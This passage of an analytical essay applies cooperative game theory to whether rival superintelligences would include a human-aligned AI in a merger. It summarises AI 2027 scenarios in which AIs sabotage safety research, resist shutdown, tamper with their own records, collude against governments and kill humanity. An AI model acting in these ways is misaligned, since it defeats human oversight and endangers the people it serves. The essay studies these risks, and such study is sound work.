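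A commenter on the talk saw no good reason to be confident that coalitions among machines would include humans, even if the machines developed something like trust and affection. The commenter noted that corporations have reputations and make agreements, but that a world containing only corporations would be dead. The worry is that people may have little to offer such a coalition. But H has 20 per cent of the strength to offer, and Y needs it to beat X.

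But balancing favours H only while some other system is the strongest. If H had 45 per cent and X had 20, X and Y would be each other's best partners and would leave H out, even though freight and proofs would have no more in common than before. This may even be the more realistic case early on, when people still own most of the power stations and chip factories and can let H use them.

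## The view that a human-aligned system would be let in as a junior partner

If X, Y and H choose partners in pairs, one of them is always left out. On a more hopeful view, all three merge and divide 100 units according to strength, and H collects 20 of them for humanity. AISafety.info suggests something like this when it says that people might come out of a value handshake tolerably well if one of the AIs is aligned with them. A fifth of everything that three superintelligences could reach would be enormous, and it might be nearly as good as the whole if human goals take few resources to meet.

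The figure of 20 units for H comes from matching each side's share to its chance of winning a war. Suppose X and Y have already joined forces against H, and a war would destroy 20 of the 100 units. If H has a one-in-five chance of winning, fighting is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16 units to H and 64 to the pair, so both sides gain from any settlement that gives H between 16 and 36. But if the stronger side always wins, fighting is worth nothing to H and 80 units to the pair, so H can expect a settlement of between 0 and 20.

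H has the same strength in both cases, so it can hope for a proportional share only if the outcome of a war between AIs is uncertain. AISafety.info casts doubt on this, predicting that superintelligences would know the outcome before any attack. If X and Y are sure they would win, H can bargain only with the damage it would do while losing.

H also has to show X and Y how strong it is without revealing the plans that make it strong. It has to check that the joint successor contains its goals, since X and Y could build one that looks after people only until H has handed over its hardware. H also has to actually be human-aligned, because if its makers are wrong about that, it will use humanity's share for something else.

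### The deals in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, follows an American AI developer, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent. Its two endings depend on what a committee decides to do about Agent-4, an OpenBrain system that seems to be sabotaging research meant to keep it under control.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which builds a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own interests. Agent-5 then bargains with China's DeepCent-2. The two AIs have different goals and neither is human-aligned, but they agree to support each other against people. In 2029 they persuade both governments to replace the two AIs with a new one, Consensus-1, which will supposedly help America, China and everyone else to flourish. Consensus-1 is really a joint successor that pursues both AIs' goals. It keeps people in luxury for a while, then in mid-2030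 kills almost all of them with biological weapons, preserving humanity as a collection of brain scans and genomes.

In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and eventually builds Safer-4, which is aligned with its American overseers. DeepCent-2 is as misaligned as before. Without the Chinese government's knowledge, it asks what Safer-4 would offer in exchange for China. Safer-4's side is stronger, so it gets the rights to most of space's resources, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 hardly cares what happens on Earth and leaves it to Safer-4. It would even accept the overthrow of the Chinese government in return for a few per cent more of space.

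The two AIs don't trust each other at all. They design another Consensus-1, this time to enforce a treaty, along with chips that can run nothing else. Both countries believe they are signing an ordinary peace agreement, although Safer-4 tells the White House about the real one. The countries replace their old chips with the new ones at the same pace. Once most of the chips in both countries run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to break the treaty would first have to fight the AI running on its own computers.

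In the race ending, the merger includes no human-aligned system. In the slowdown ending, the systems stay largely separate and wary of each other, and the human-aligned one is the senior partner. Neither ending shows a weak human-aligned system getting a small share from stronger systems. The slowdown ending also shows that a human-aligned AI may act for only some humans. Safer-4 tells DeepCent-2 of its plan to settle the universe one day with Americans and their allies, and the Chinese government falls in a coup that the AIs have planned for years.

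A follow-up scenario is closer to the hopeful view. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Agent-4 resists being shut down. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies with DeepCent's misaligned AI, later called Deep-2. The two run hundreds of thousands of copies of themselves as one interdependent organization. Alone, each would probably end up powerless against the United States, so they have the kind of reason to combine that X and Y would have if H were the strongest.

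The United States has Elara-3, which is human-aligned, but the government has trouble finding that out. The government orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other, but Agent-4 tampers with its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the results leave human experts unsure. Later, Agent-4 and Deep-2 get control of weapons in several countries and offer a settlement. Deep-2 gets 50 per cent of space, Agent-4 gets 25 per cent, and Elara-3 gets the other 25 per cent, along with Earth. A third Consensus-1 enforces the deal.

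Elara-3 gets the junior partner's share even though its side would probably win a war. Shortly before the final crisis, the two misaligned AIs put their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent. If shares followed the odds, they would get about a tenth of space, but they get three quarters. In the scenario, Elara-3 accepts this because war would kill a great many people, which matters to it and not to the other two, and because it would rather have a small share for certain than risk losing everything.

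If all of space is worth 1 to Elara-3 and it has a 90 per cent chance of winning the war, refusing the deal is worth 0.9, minus however much the deaths in the war matter to it. Elara-3 should accept a quarter of space only if a quarter is worth more than that. It might be, if people need very little of space or the war would be bad enough. But in that case, an AI that cares about people is easier to extort than one that doesn't, and H would face the same problem with X and Y.

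These stories aren't evidence about what AIs would do, since the writers chose who would be strong, who would be honest and whether the deal would hold. The follow-up's author says he chose the version in which it holds largely because it was easier to work out. He tried other endings without this kind of enforcer and ran into problems, but he doesn't know whether that reflects something about the world or a lack of imagination. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project finds the events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", although he says similar things often happen in the group's exercises on such crises. The stories are useful for showing how many separate things have to go right before a human-aligned system gets anything.

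### Whether law among AIs would protect humans

Robin Hanson's case for a human share doesn't require any of the AIs to be human-aligned. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he describes asking his law and economics students what sort of robots they wanted in the future. Most wanted weak, short-lived ones without values of their own. Experts at a workshop were willing to accept powerful robots but thought it very important that they have the right values.

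Hanson thinks both groups missed what matters most. Someone who has to move abroad picks a country by whether they can make a living there and whether anyone will rob them, not by how its people answer a survey about values. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, Hanson would want them to be productive and law-abiding. His comparison with retirees applies to a later period, when people would depend on the robots' own law to protect their property.

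A majority can always change or ignore the law, so Hanson had to explain why it wouldn't. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he notes that everyone else could gang up on retirees now but doesn't. Organizing the attack would take a lot of effort, and a successful one would make the next one easier, so each attacker would have to wonder who would be next. Retirees also have ties throughout society, so they would hear about the plan early and could retaliate or suggest a different victim.

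These reasons might only work among people, who mostly don't want to rob their grandparents anyway. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* tries to separate the effect of law from the effect of sympathy. It describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated. Anyone who plots to break the promise risks being punished before enough others have joined, and anyone who joins risks becoming a later victim. Neither risk depends on kindness, so both could restrain AIs that don't care about people. But the protection is weaker if a few agents hold most of the power, or if the victims are obviously different from everyone else. If AIs robbed only humans, the other AIs could regard humans as a special case and not worry about being robbed next.

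X, Y and H are badly placed for this kind of law because there are only three of them. Y still has a selfish reason to want H protected, since destroying H with X would leave Y alone with a stronger X.

A merger removes that reason, because afterwards there is no separate Y for X to attack. This is why Dai's reply to Hanson, that AIs able to merge won't need law among themselves, is so damaging. Dai concludes in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that trying to preserve today's legal institutions into the AI era would probably be futile. He adds that even if many people lived on in retirement, humanity would still lose an astronomical amount compared with what it could have had.

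Dai's reply depends on merging being easy and fast. If it is difficult or slow, AIs will need another way to settle disputes, and law is an obvious candidate. H doesn't need law if it joins the merger, because the successor shares its goals. If X and Y merge without H, they have no disputes left with each other that would make them want law.

The follow-up to "AI 2027" compares Consensus-1 to a government that people accept so that their neighbours can't steal from them. This seems to partly support Hanson, since even AIs that can build a common successor end up with a kind of law. But Hanson hoped for a law that would protect humans because AIs needed it for themselves and making exceptions would be risky. The AIs write Consensus-1's terms to suit the parties to the deal. Many of the world's leaders accept it without understanding it, and it betrays them.

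### Why a stronger AI might tax humans instead of robbing them

The economics of bandits and kings suggests that an AI could have reason to restrain itself even without law or sympathy. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it. If humans can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by putting up with it, their threat is believable and the AI buys the zinc.

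Thompson then takes away the humans' advantages one at a time. The AI becomes too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals nearby, and humans can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. If the AI takes everything, it gets S this year and only s in each later year, because people have fled. If it skims, it gets a moderate amount, T, every year. The AI values next year's zinc at a fraction δ of this year's, so a patient AI has a δ close to 1. It skims if

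δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The left side is what the AI loses later by driving people away, discounted by a year, and the right side is what it gains now by taking everything. If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the condition becomes 8δ ≥ 4. The AI skims if next year's zinc is worth at least half as much to it as this year's.

Thompson next supposes that the rivals disappear and humans have nowhere to go. The same inequality still applies, because people who have just lost all their zinc have little reason to produce more. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in his subjects' output, since he takes a cut of it every year. A patient AI would therefore tax people but leave them enough to keep working. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can make backups and has no natural lifespan.

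In the last version, the AI gets only one chance to take anything. Humans respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance, and it will if zinc delivered later is worth more to it than ignoring humans altogether. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

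If X and Y merge, the protection that came from their rivalry disappears. Thompson himself lists collusion between AIs as one way humans could lose their exit. The argument from taxation still holds, and a merger could strengthen it. Two rivals that each expect the other to grab the zinc have a reason to grab it first, while a merged agent can wait.

The more serious weakness is the assumption that humans stay worth taxing. Thompson argues that an AI could be better than people at producing zinc and still leave the job to them, because it has more valuable uses for its computing power. That argument doesn't settle who should have the land and energy that people use. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* considers an AI so cheap that it could replace a person at once and make better use of the same resources. In that case, s in Thompson's inequality would no longer be small. If the AI's own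 machines earned 7 a year once it had seized the resources, compared with 6 a year from taxing people, no amount of patience would make it prefer the tax.

The weaker party in the model is humanity, and H doesn't fit that role well. A miner who has lost everything may stop digging, but H's chips and power stations would work just as well for X and Y after being seized. If X and Y taxed H instead, they would leave a rival able to rearm. H's position is closer to the opening version of the model, in which the victim can make theft less worthwhile. Taxation also falls well short of partnership, because humans would survive but the AI would set the rate.

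### Whether a share would last

A share granted by stronger parties is safe only while they gain from granting it. X and Y might need H's help to win a war and have no use for H afterwards. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* says in its commentary that the best policy for each of its misaligned AIs is to cooperate while that helps and defect once it can seize power alone. In its scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 cooperate at first because neither can win without the other.

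The best reply is that H doesn't have to stay useful if X and Y can no longer take back its share. If all three build the successor together and it controls most of the hardware, the terms can outlast the balance of power that produced them. The danger lies in getting to that point. In the follow-up scenario, the new chips take nearly a year to make. For the first few months, the countries shut down roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. Inspection devices on the servers later let them restore the connections, but the deal could still collapse at any time. Even once Consensus-1 is running, the AIs aren't entirely sure that it has the goals they tried to give it.

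A reliable successor would make H's share last, but X and Y would first have to agree to it. H would have to bargain while it still had something they wanted or feared. Agent-4 and Deep-2 are in that position in the scenario, since they expect Elara-3 to outgrow them soon. They turn a temporary advantage into permanent rights by threatening mass death. H acts for humanity, so it could hardly make the same threat credibly. It would have to rely on the damage it could do to X's and Y's machines, or on terms that people had offered in advance.

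## When leaving a member out pays

X and Y gain by leaving H out of their merger only if they lose less that way than by letting it in. The *cost of exclusion* is what they lose by leaving H out, mainly through the damage H does in a fight. The *cost of inclusion* is what the merger loses by letting H in, such as the time and computing power used to check H's promises. H's share of the gains counts as neither cost, because handing H a power station, for example, leaves the three systems together no poorer, while a war or a long inspection uses resources up.

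This distinction weakens one argument for exclusion. Ruthenis points out that AIs would have to share the universe with every party they added. X and Y would like to keep what H asks for, but if they would lose more by fighting H, they are better off giving it up. H can also lower its demand until they would lose less by agreeing than by fighting, at least down to the minimum that people need.

### One prize and three kinds of war

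This game is an invented illustration, not a published model of AI systems. X, Y and H again have 45, 35 and 20 per cent of the strength, and they want to divide a prize worth 1. They can split it however they like, and their agreements are binding. Each system wants the largest expected share it can get. If all three merge, they keep the whole prize, so v(X,Y,H) = 1. In cases A and B, a war destroys a fraction d of the prize. The cases differ in how a side's strength affects its chance of winning.

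In case A, war is a lottery in which a group's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength, p(S). A group S that fights can therefore expect

v(S) = (1 − d) × p(S)

If d is 0.2, fighting is worth 0.64 to X and Y together and 0.16 to H, while a merger that divides the prize in proportion to power gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Every group S gets p(S) by joining and only (1 − d) × p(S) by fighting, so this division is in the core, and nobody gains by excluding H. Even if war destroyed nothing, X and Y would only break even by excluding H.

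The hope that H could join as a junior partner rests on this arithmetic. It also applies to humans with no AI on their side, but if they had a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning, dividing the prize in proportion to power would give them a thousandth of it.

In case B, the stronger side always wins and takes everything the war leaves. Any two of the systems can beat the third, so each pair is worth 1 − d. A system on its own is worth nothing, because the other two combine against it. If the shares of X, Y and H are x, y and h, the division is in the core when no pair could do better alone:

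- x + y ≥ 1 − d
- x + h ≥ 1 − d
- y + h ≥ 1 − d

Each share appears twice on the left, so the left sides of the three lines add up to twice the whole prize. This gives 2 ≥ 3(1 − d), or d ≥ 1/3. An equal split satisfies all three lines whenever d is at least 1/3. The core is therefore non-empty exactly when war would destroy at least a third of the prize.

At d = 0.4, each pair is worth 0.6. No member can get more than 0.4, because the other two need at least 0.6 between them. Each member therefore gets at least 0.2, since the other two can take at most 0.8 together. These limits are the same for X and H, even though X is more than twice as strong. They would still be the same if H had 2 per cent of the strength and X and Y had 49 per cent each, because H could still decide the war.

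At d = 0.2, each pair is worth 0.8. An equal three-way split gives a pair only 0.67, so X and Y leave and take 0.4 each. H then offers Y 0.45 and keeps 0.35. X responds by offering H 0.4 and keeping 0.4. Y now has nothing, so it has good reason to bid again. Bringing everyone back in doesn't end the bidding. The core is empty because when three shares add up to 1, some pair has at most two thirds and can always get 0.8 by leaving.

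Any of the three could end up outside, so this isn't the same as X and Y excluding H. Weaker tests of stability don't settle whether H would be left out. Suppose fighting uses up none of the prize, so any pair can take all of it. Under one test, the stable set contains three outcomes. In each, two systems get half the prize apiece and the third gets nothing, so H is left out in one of the three. Under another test, an objection doesn't count if the threatened party can match the offer made to its former partner without becoming worse off. This test selects an equal split among all three, which makes H a full member.

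In practice, the bidding stops when two systems do something irrevocable, such as handing their resources to a joint successor, so H could lose its place while people were still approving an offer. Y and H also have less reason to side with each other than they seemed to have when the winners divided everything in proportion to strength, because X can now offer either of them more than a proportional share.

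In case C, an attacker needs a large share of the total strength to win, say 70 per cent. X and Y together have 80 per cent, but X and H have only 65, and Y and H only 55. H can still do damage e before it loses to X and Y, so v(X,Y) = 1 − e. Every other pair and every single system is worth 0. Since X and Y can get 1 − e without H, they need at least that much between them in any deal that includes it, and H gets at most e.

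If e is 0.1, the core includes one division that gives H a tenth of the prize and another that gives it nothing. H still has 20 per cent of the strength, but it is no longer pivotal. A merger that gives H nothing is mathematically stable, though the humans behind H would see it as surrender. MIRI expects humans themselves to be in a position close to case C with e near zero.

In all three cases, a member of a stable merger can't get more than the others would lose by leaving it out. The same limit applies in case B if the systems differ in how much damage they do. The shares must add up to 1, and none can exceed the loss from excluding its owner, so a merger can be stable only if the three losses add up to at least 1. If the others would lose 0.5 by leaving out X, 0.4 by leaving out Y and 0.1 by leaving out H, exactly one division is stable, and H gets 0.1 of the prize. If H could do only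 0.05 of damage, the core would be empty, and X, Y and H would all lose their secure shares.

### What it costs to let H in

Now suppose merging all three systems uses up an amount c, so v(X,Y,H) = 1 − c. For example, writing one successor for three sets of goals might take longer than writing one for two, especially if human goals are hard to state.

In case C, X and Y still need 1 − e, but the total to divide is now only 1 − c. Inclusion is stable when c ≤ e, and H can get at most e − c. If people need some minimum share m, the condition becomes m + c ≤ e. In case A, the merger can absorb any c up to d.

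Case B is much less forgiving. The same addition as before gives 2(1 − c) ≥ 3(1 − d), so inclusion is stable only when

c ≤ (3d − 1) / 2

At d = 0.4, c can be no more than 0.1, a quarter of what a war would destroy. The limit is this low because the merger has to be better than war and also leave every pair with at least as much as that pair could take for itself.

| Case | What X and Y can secure without H | H's share in a stable merger if c = 0 | Highest c that keeps inclusion stable |
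|---|---|---|---|
| A: chances match strength | 0.8(1 − d) | 0.2(1 − d) to 0.2 + 0.8d | d |
| B: any two win and take all | 1 − d | 1 − 2d to d, for d from 1/3 to 1/2 | (3d − 1)/2 |
| C: only X and Y can win | 1 − e | 0 to e | e |

The limit in case B assumes that the cost arises only when all three merge. If c is the cost of checking H, it also arises when X or Y merges with H alone. A pair that includes H is then worth 1 − d − c, which makes leaving the merger to pair with H less attractive. The merger is now stable when d is at least 1/3 and c is no more than d. At d = 0.4 and c = 0.1, X and Y can each get up to 0.4, while H gets between 0.1 and 0.3.

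A loss that arises in every merger H joins comes out of H's share, but a loss that arises only when all three systems merge can prevent that merger. If H can pay for its own inspection in advance, it has reason to, because its partners then lose less by admitting it.

### A general test for stability

Adding up three pairs works for three systems. With more systems, there are many more groups to check. The mathematicians Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently found the general test in the 1960s, and Shapley published his version in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967).

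Suppose each system has one day to divide among the groups it belongs to. A group produces only while all its members are present, and in half a day it produces half its worth. X, Y and H could each spend half the day in each of their two pairs. In case B, the three pairs would then produce a total of 3 × ½ × (1 − d). At d = 0.2 that is 1.2, more than the 1 they get by spending the whole day as a single group.

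A game is *balanced* if no timetable of this kind produces more than the grand coalition does. The core is non-empty if and only if the game is balanced, a result known as the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. According to *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025), Bondareva derived it from linear programming (finding the best value under a set of linear limits), and Shapley gave a short proof using the geometry of cones.

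Players may not all merge even when merging everyone creates the most value. *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games* (2015) gives a small example. Three players earn nothing alone, any pair earns 3/4, and all three together earn 1. Joining two groups always raises the total, but the half-day timetable produces 1.125, so the core is empty. This is case B with d = 0.25.

The theorem also applies to Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences if they are equally strong, any eleven can take everything, and a war destroys the same fraction d of the prize whichever majority wins. In an equal merger, any eleven members together have 55 per cent of the prize. They will stay only if war would leave them no more than that, so d has to be at least 0.45, compared with 0.33 for three systems. By this measure, a merger of everyone gets harder to hold together as the number of equal members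 grows, though shutting out nine superintelligences would probably also do more damage than shutting out one.

### What the others do after a split

In case B, X alone was worth nothing under the cautious assumption that Y and H would combine against it. Robert Thrall and William Lucas addressed this dependence on an assumption in 1963 by making a group's worth depend on how everyone else has grouped. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, list the cautious assumption among several others. Under the *gamma* assumption, each outsider stands alone, and under the *delta* assumption, the outsiders form a single group.

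Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let a group that is thinking of leaving assign a probability to each way the outsiders might organize themselves. These beliefs may be wrong. In case B, suppose X thinks there is a chance q that Y and H will not combine after it leaves. If they stay apart, X is the strongest of three separate systems and takes 1 − d. At d = 0.4, leaving is worth 0.6q to X, while a stable merger can give it at most 0.4. If q is above two thirds, no division will keep X in the merger, and the core is empty. The merger therefore depends partly on X seeing that Y and H are ready to act together.

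In the main three-player example that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos work through, however, a player who leaves does better if the other two stay together, so it remains in the grand coalition if it thinks that is unlikely enough. Whether the others staying together deters a departure or rewards it depends on how the groups affect each other. X would be worse off if Y and H stayed together because they would attack it. In some economic contests, a lone player benefits when its rivals combine because they then compete less fiercely.

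No assumption about outsiders guarantees that a stable arrangement exists. *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (2025) gives an example with three agents and no stable partition. If agents 1 and 3 pair up, 3 leaves to pair with 2. Then 2 leaves to pair with 1, and 1 leaves to pair with 3 again. This cycle doesn't depend on the agents being able to divide shares freely, so the circular bidding in case B isn't just a result of haggling over percentages.

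### A contest model in which everyone joins

In *When does universal peace prevail?*, Bloch, Sánchez-Pagés and Soubeyran (2006) reach a more peaceful conclusion. They ask why states, firms and lobbies fight when they could all agree to share. Their model resembles case A, except that the players choose how hard to fight.

In the simplest version, equal players compete for a prize. Each chooses how much effort to put in, and the cost rises with the square of the effort, so doubling the effort quadruples the cost. A group's chance of winning is its share of everybody's total effort, and the winning group's members split the prize equally. If all the players join one group, nobody spends anything on fighting, so universal agreement is efficient. Dividing into separate groups wastes effort without making the prize any larger.

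With three players and a prize of 1, the figures in the 2002 working version by Bloch and colleagues come to:

| Groups | The first player gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| All three together | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| One alone against a pair | 0.375 | 0.219 |
| All three separate | 0.222 | 0.222 |

A player gains by leaving if the other two stay together. Each member of the pair would get only half the prize if they won, so each makes half as much effort as the lone player, and their combined effort equals its own. The lone player wins half the time and keeps the whole prize. But the other two would each do slightly better apart, getting 0.222 instead of 0.219. A player that expects them to separate therefore expects to get 0.222 by leaving, compared with 0.333 by staying.

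Bloch and colleagues then build this foresight into a sequential game. One player proposes a group that includes itself, and the other proposed members accept or refuse in turn. If they all accept, the group forms permanently and a player outside it makes the next proposal. A player that refuses makes a counter-proposal. Bloch and colleagues solve the game backwards from the end. Once any group has formed, every remaining player does best by standing alone. With three players, the first mover can therefore expect 0.222 alone, 0.219 in a pair or 0.333 with everyone, so it proposes the grand coalition. The same reasoning works for any number of players, and universal agreement is the only equilibrium.

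In the basic version, members of a group decide separately how much effort to contribute. Bloch and colleagues also have a second version in which members coordinate their effort. This is closer to the case of X, Y and H, because a merged AI would make one decision for the whole group. A group that coordinates fights harder, and a lone player facing a coordinated pair gets only 0.29. With three players, a member no longer gains by leaving, even if the other two stay together. With four, a member who leaves neither gains nor loses, and with five or more, leaving is again a gain if the rest stay together.

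Expulsion is a bigger worry for H than the temptation to leave. The same figures apply to expulsion, because one player faces two whether it left or was forced out. In either version of the model, each member of the pair gets less than a quarter of the prize, when it could have had a third if all three had stayed together. X and Y would therefore have no reason to shut H out in this model.

The result applies to H only if H can fight on roughly equal terms. Humans without such an AI would be much weaker than the players in the model, and a weak player that superintelligences can defeat with little loss is closer to case C. The result also depends on the equal split. If H brought a fifth of the strength and demanded a third of the prize, X and Y might prefer to fight it.

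Bloch and colleagues also study conflicts over policy, in which losers care who wins. The players' positions lie along a line, each player wants a policy close to its own position, and a winning group chooses the midpoint of its members' positions. Universal agreement is still efficient, provided that each extra step away from a player's position hurts at least as much as the one before. In the basic version, a player at one end may gain by breaking away if the others stay together, but it doesn't gain if the others coordinate their effort. A merger of players with very different goals can therefore survive in this model even when an extreme member dislikes the chosen policy.

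The model predicts too much peace. Bloch and colleagues admit that their results leave them "somewhat dissatisfied", since real groups fight all the time, and they suspect that group identity and ethnic belonging explain much of this fighting. AIs might lack those attachments, in which case the model would fit them better than it fits people. But the model also leaves out some purely strategic reasons to fight, because it considers departures by only one player at a time and rules out side payments. Three earlier models by Kyung Hwan Baik and coauthors, in which each unit of effort costs the same, tend to produce groups of about half the players. Changing how costs rise and how players join may be enough to produce two blocs instead of universal peace.

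*A Dynamic Theory of Secession* models groups within a country over time and gives another reason to hope that strong members might keep a weak one in. If the group out of power is small enough, the group in power can always keep the peace by offering it an acceptable share of the surplus. Conflict can break out when the smaller group's size doesn't match what it contributes. This suggests that H might get a modest share if X and Y need something it produces. In the model, though, the smaller group is threatening to leave, whereas X and Y could take H's chips after a quick victory.

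### What superintelligent systems might change

If superintelligences can forecast the result of a war, as AISafety.info expects, the lottery in case A disappears and they are in case B or C. This would help a weak H that can decide who wins, as long as war is destructive enough, and hurt one that can't.

X and Y might also lose much less from war than in the examples with round numbers. If the prize is a galaxy, as the critic in the Drexler thread supposed, a war that killed everyone on Earth might destroy only a billionth of its value to X and Y. In case B, d would then be far below a third, so the core would be empty. In case C, H could get at most a billionth. The losses from excluding H could protect H only if fighting put a large part of the wider prize at risk, for example by giving the winner's rivals time to seize it.

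The games also assume that each extra tenth of the prize is worth as much as the last, which may not be true for H. Suppose H gets everything it wants from a tenth of the prize. Then even at d = 0.2 in case B, a merger that gives H 0.1 and the others 0.45 each is stable, though it would not be if all three AIs always wanted more. X and Y get 0.9 together in the merger and could get only 0.8 by leaving. X could offer H a bigger share to break away with it, but H would gain nothing from the extra share and would face a war.

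AIs can copy themselves, which also makes it hard to decide who counts as a member. If H made one copy of itself in the contest model, there would be four members, and H and its copy would together get half the prize under an equal split. X and Y would respond by copying themselves too. A merger between AIs would therefore have to divide the prize according to the resources each party brings, and a party could still try to hide some of its resources or exaggerate them.

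Copying could also undo the contest model's peaceful result, which depends on the resources needed for each extra unit of effort rising steeply. An AI that builds one weapons factory can use the same design for the next, so its thousandth unit of effort might take no more resources than its first. The models that produce groups of half the players assume that every unit of effort takes the same resources.

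Fast coordination among outsiders can make a merger safer or give a player more reason to leave. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos justify some of the beliefs in their model by noting that the more outsiders there are, the harder it is for them to form large groups. Superintelligences that can read each other's code might form such groups easily. That would make the merger safer in case B, where X would leave only if it expected Y and H to stay apart. But in the basic contest model, a lone player would have more reason to leave if its rivals could commit to staying together.

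All these games also assume that agreements are binding. If X and Y can form only a non-binding alliance, each has to consider what the other will do once H is gone.

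## Whether the partners can trust each other after they have won

Suppose X and Y agree to remove H and share everything, but they have only each other's promise to rely on. Once H is gone, X has 45 of the remaining 80 units of strength and Y has 35, so X can remove Y as well. If Y expects this, it will refuse to help X against H. H then survives because X and Y can't trust each other, even though neither cares about H.

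The economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin built a theory of ruling groups on this reasoning in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), published in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. Each member of a society has a fixed amount of power, and nobody can make a binding promise at any stage. Any group with more than half the power can remove everyone else for good, without any loss to itself. The survivors can then do the same to each other, until nobody wants to go further. Those who are left divide the prize in proportion to their power, and the others get nothing.

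In this model, a coalition is *self-enforcing* if no subgroup is both able and willing to remove the other members. A single member is self-enforcing because there is nobody left to remove. A pair is self-enforcing only if its members are exactly equal, because otherwise the stronger has more than half the power and can take everything. In a trio of unequal members where nobody has half the power, any two could remove the third, but the weaker of the two would then be removed next. That member therefore refuses to take part, and the trio holds. Acemoglu and colleagues say more generally that a coalition is safe because the smaller groups that could overthrow it would not last.

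The theory fits the first Roman triumvirate but not the second. Caesar, Pompey and Crassus shared power until Crassus died in battle in 53 BC, and within four years Caesar and Pompey were at war. In the second triumvirate, Octavian forced out Lepidus, the weakest of the three, in 36 BC while Antony was still a rival. Octavian and Antony fought each other soon afterwards, as the theory would predict, but the danger of that war hadn't stopped Octavian from removing Lepidus.

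### More power can cost a member its place

Suppose three systems have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two have a majority of the 12 units, but no pair would last, so all three stay. H is safe whichever of the three powers it has, as it is in the running example.

If a fourth system with a power of 10 joins, the total is 22, so a group needs more than 11 to win. The systems with 3, 4 and 5 have 12 between them and would stay together afterwards, so they remove the system with 10. H survives unless it is that system.

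The result is different when the systems have powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10. A group now needs more than 11.5 to remove the others. The three weaker systems have 13 between them, so they could remove the strongest. But the system with 7 would then have more than half of the remaining power and could remove the other two, so those two won't join. The systems with 4, 7 and 10 have 21 between them, and none of them has more than half of that. They can trust their group to last, so they remove the system with 2.

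H's chances of survival therefore don't rise steadily with its power. Suppose the other three systems have power levels of 4, 7 and 10, and H starts with 2, which is too little to survive. If H has 8, the 4 and the 7 join it in removing the 10. If H has 12, the other three combine and remove H. H is safe again only above 21, because it can then defeat the other three together. A human-aligned system that builds up its strength to protect itself could therefore prompt the others to remove it, unless it gets through the dangerous range before they act.

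The theory depends only on power, so it applies to humans as well as to H. Suppose humans have 1 unit of power, alongside X, Y and H. Only the trio of X, Y and H could remove humans and then stay together. H would refuse because it acts for humanity, and X and Y couldn't trust each other enough to do it without H. In this case humans are safer with a human-aligned system in the trio, even though that system has only a fifth of the strength.

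This protection has limits. If X is about to outgrow Y and H together, Y has good reason to remove X first with H's help. But Y would then have more power than H and could remove H too. The balancing that Millidge describes would save Y, but would save H only if Y could commit to sparing H afterwards.

Jandoc (2016), in *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*, found that coalitions can stop being self-enforcing when power grows with winnings and the leader's power grows faster than the other members'. If every member's power grows by the same percentage, nothing changes, since each keeps the same fraction of the total. Jandoc and Juarez (2017) also let losers take part in later rounds, which makes more sense for political parties than for an AI whose rivals now own its hardware.

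The assumption that hurts a weak H most is that removing a system destroys none of the prize. With strengths of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the three stronger systems would have 21/23 of the prize, about 91 per cent, if they let the weakest stay. They gain by removing it only if the fight destroys less than about 9 per cent of the prize. A weak H that could destroy more than that would be safe from these three.

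### How people played the game

Students at the University of Hawaii played a version of this game for money, with powers of 20, 35 and 45, the same as the strengths of H, Y and X. One player, chosen at random, proposed a winning group and the others voted. Anyone outside an approved group was eliminated. The members could then stop and divide the pot in proportion to their power, or continue until a single player had all of it. If everyone had reasoned as the theory assumes, all three players would have stayed in every game.

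In the first few games, one player took the whole pot at least half the time. The trio survived in about 30 per cent of the early games and 40 per cent of the later ones. It survived in 62 per cent of final games worth $50, compared with 40 per cent of those worth $5 or $20, although that difference wasn't statistically significant in the simplest test.

The player in Y's position caused most of the trouble for the player in H's. When students with 35 made the opening proposal, they invited the student with 20 to join them against the strongest player 73 per cent of the time. Students with 20 accepted about half of the two-player offers they received, and sometimes proposed pairing with the student with 35 themselves. When that pair formed, the student with 35 went on to take everything in 79 per cent of cases. So H has to worry about an attractive offer from Y as well as about X and Y plotting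 against it.

The students with 20 became more careful with practice. Preston, who designed an experiment in which three players raced tokens to a finish line, had expected something like this. He argued that competitive people in a weak position would be drawn to the strongest partner available, but would learn from experience that they did better with other weak players. A superintelligent H should need less experience to learn this, but if it chose wrongly the first time, it would not get another chance.

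### When promises bind

If X and Y merge into a joint successor, X no longer has an army to use against Y. This removes the distrust between them that protected H, but H may also be able to bind itself to a partner.

Suppose any group of systems can merge irrevocably, and the members divide the prize in proportion to their power. Each system then wants to be in the winning group with the least total power, because its share will be largest there. The sociologist William Gamson made a similar prediction in 1961. The next year, the political scientist William Riker argued that players who compete for a fixed prize and know enough about each other will form coalitions just large enough to win.

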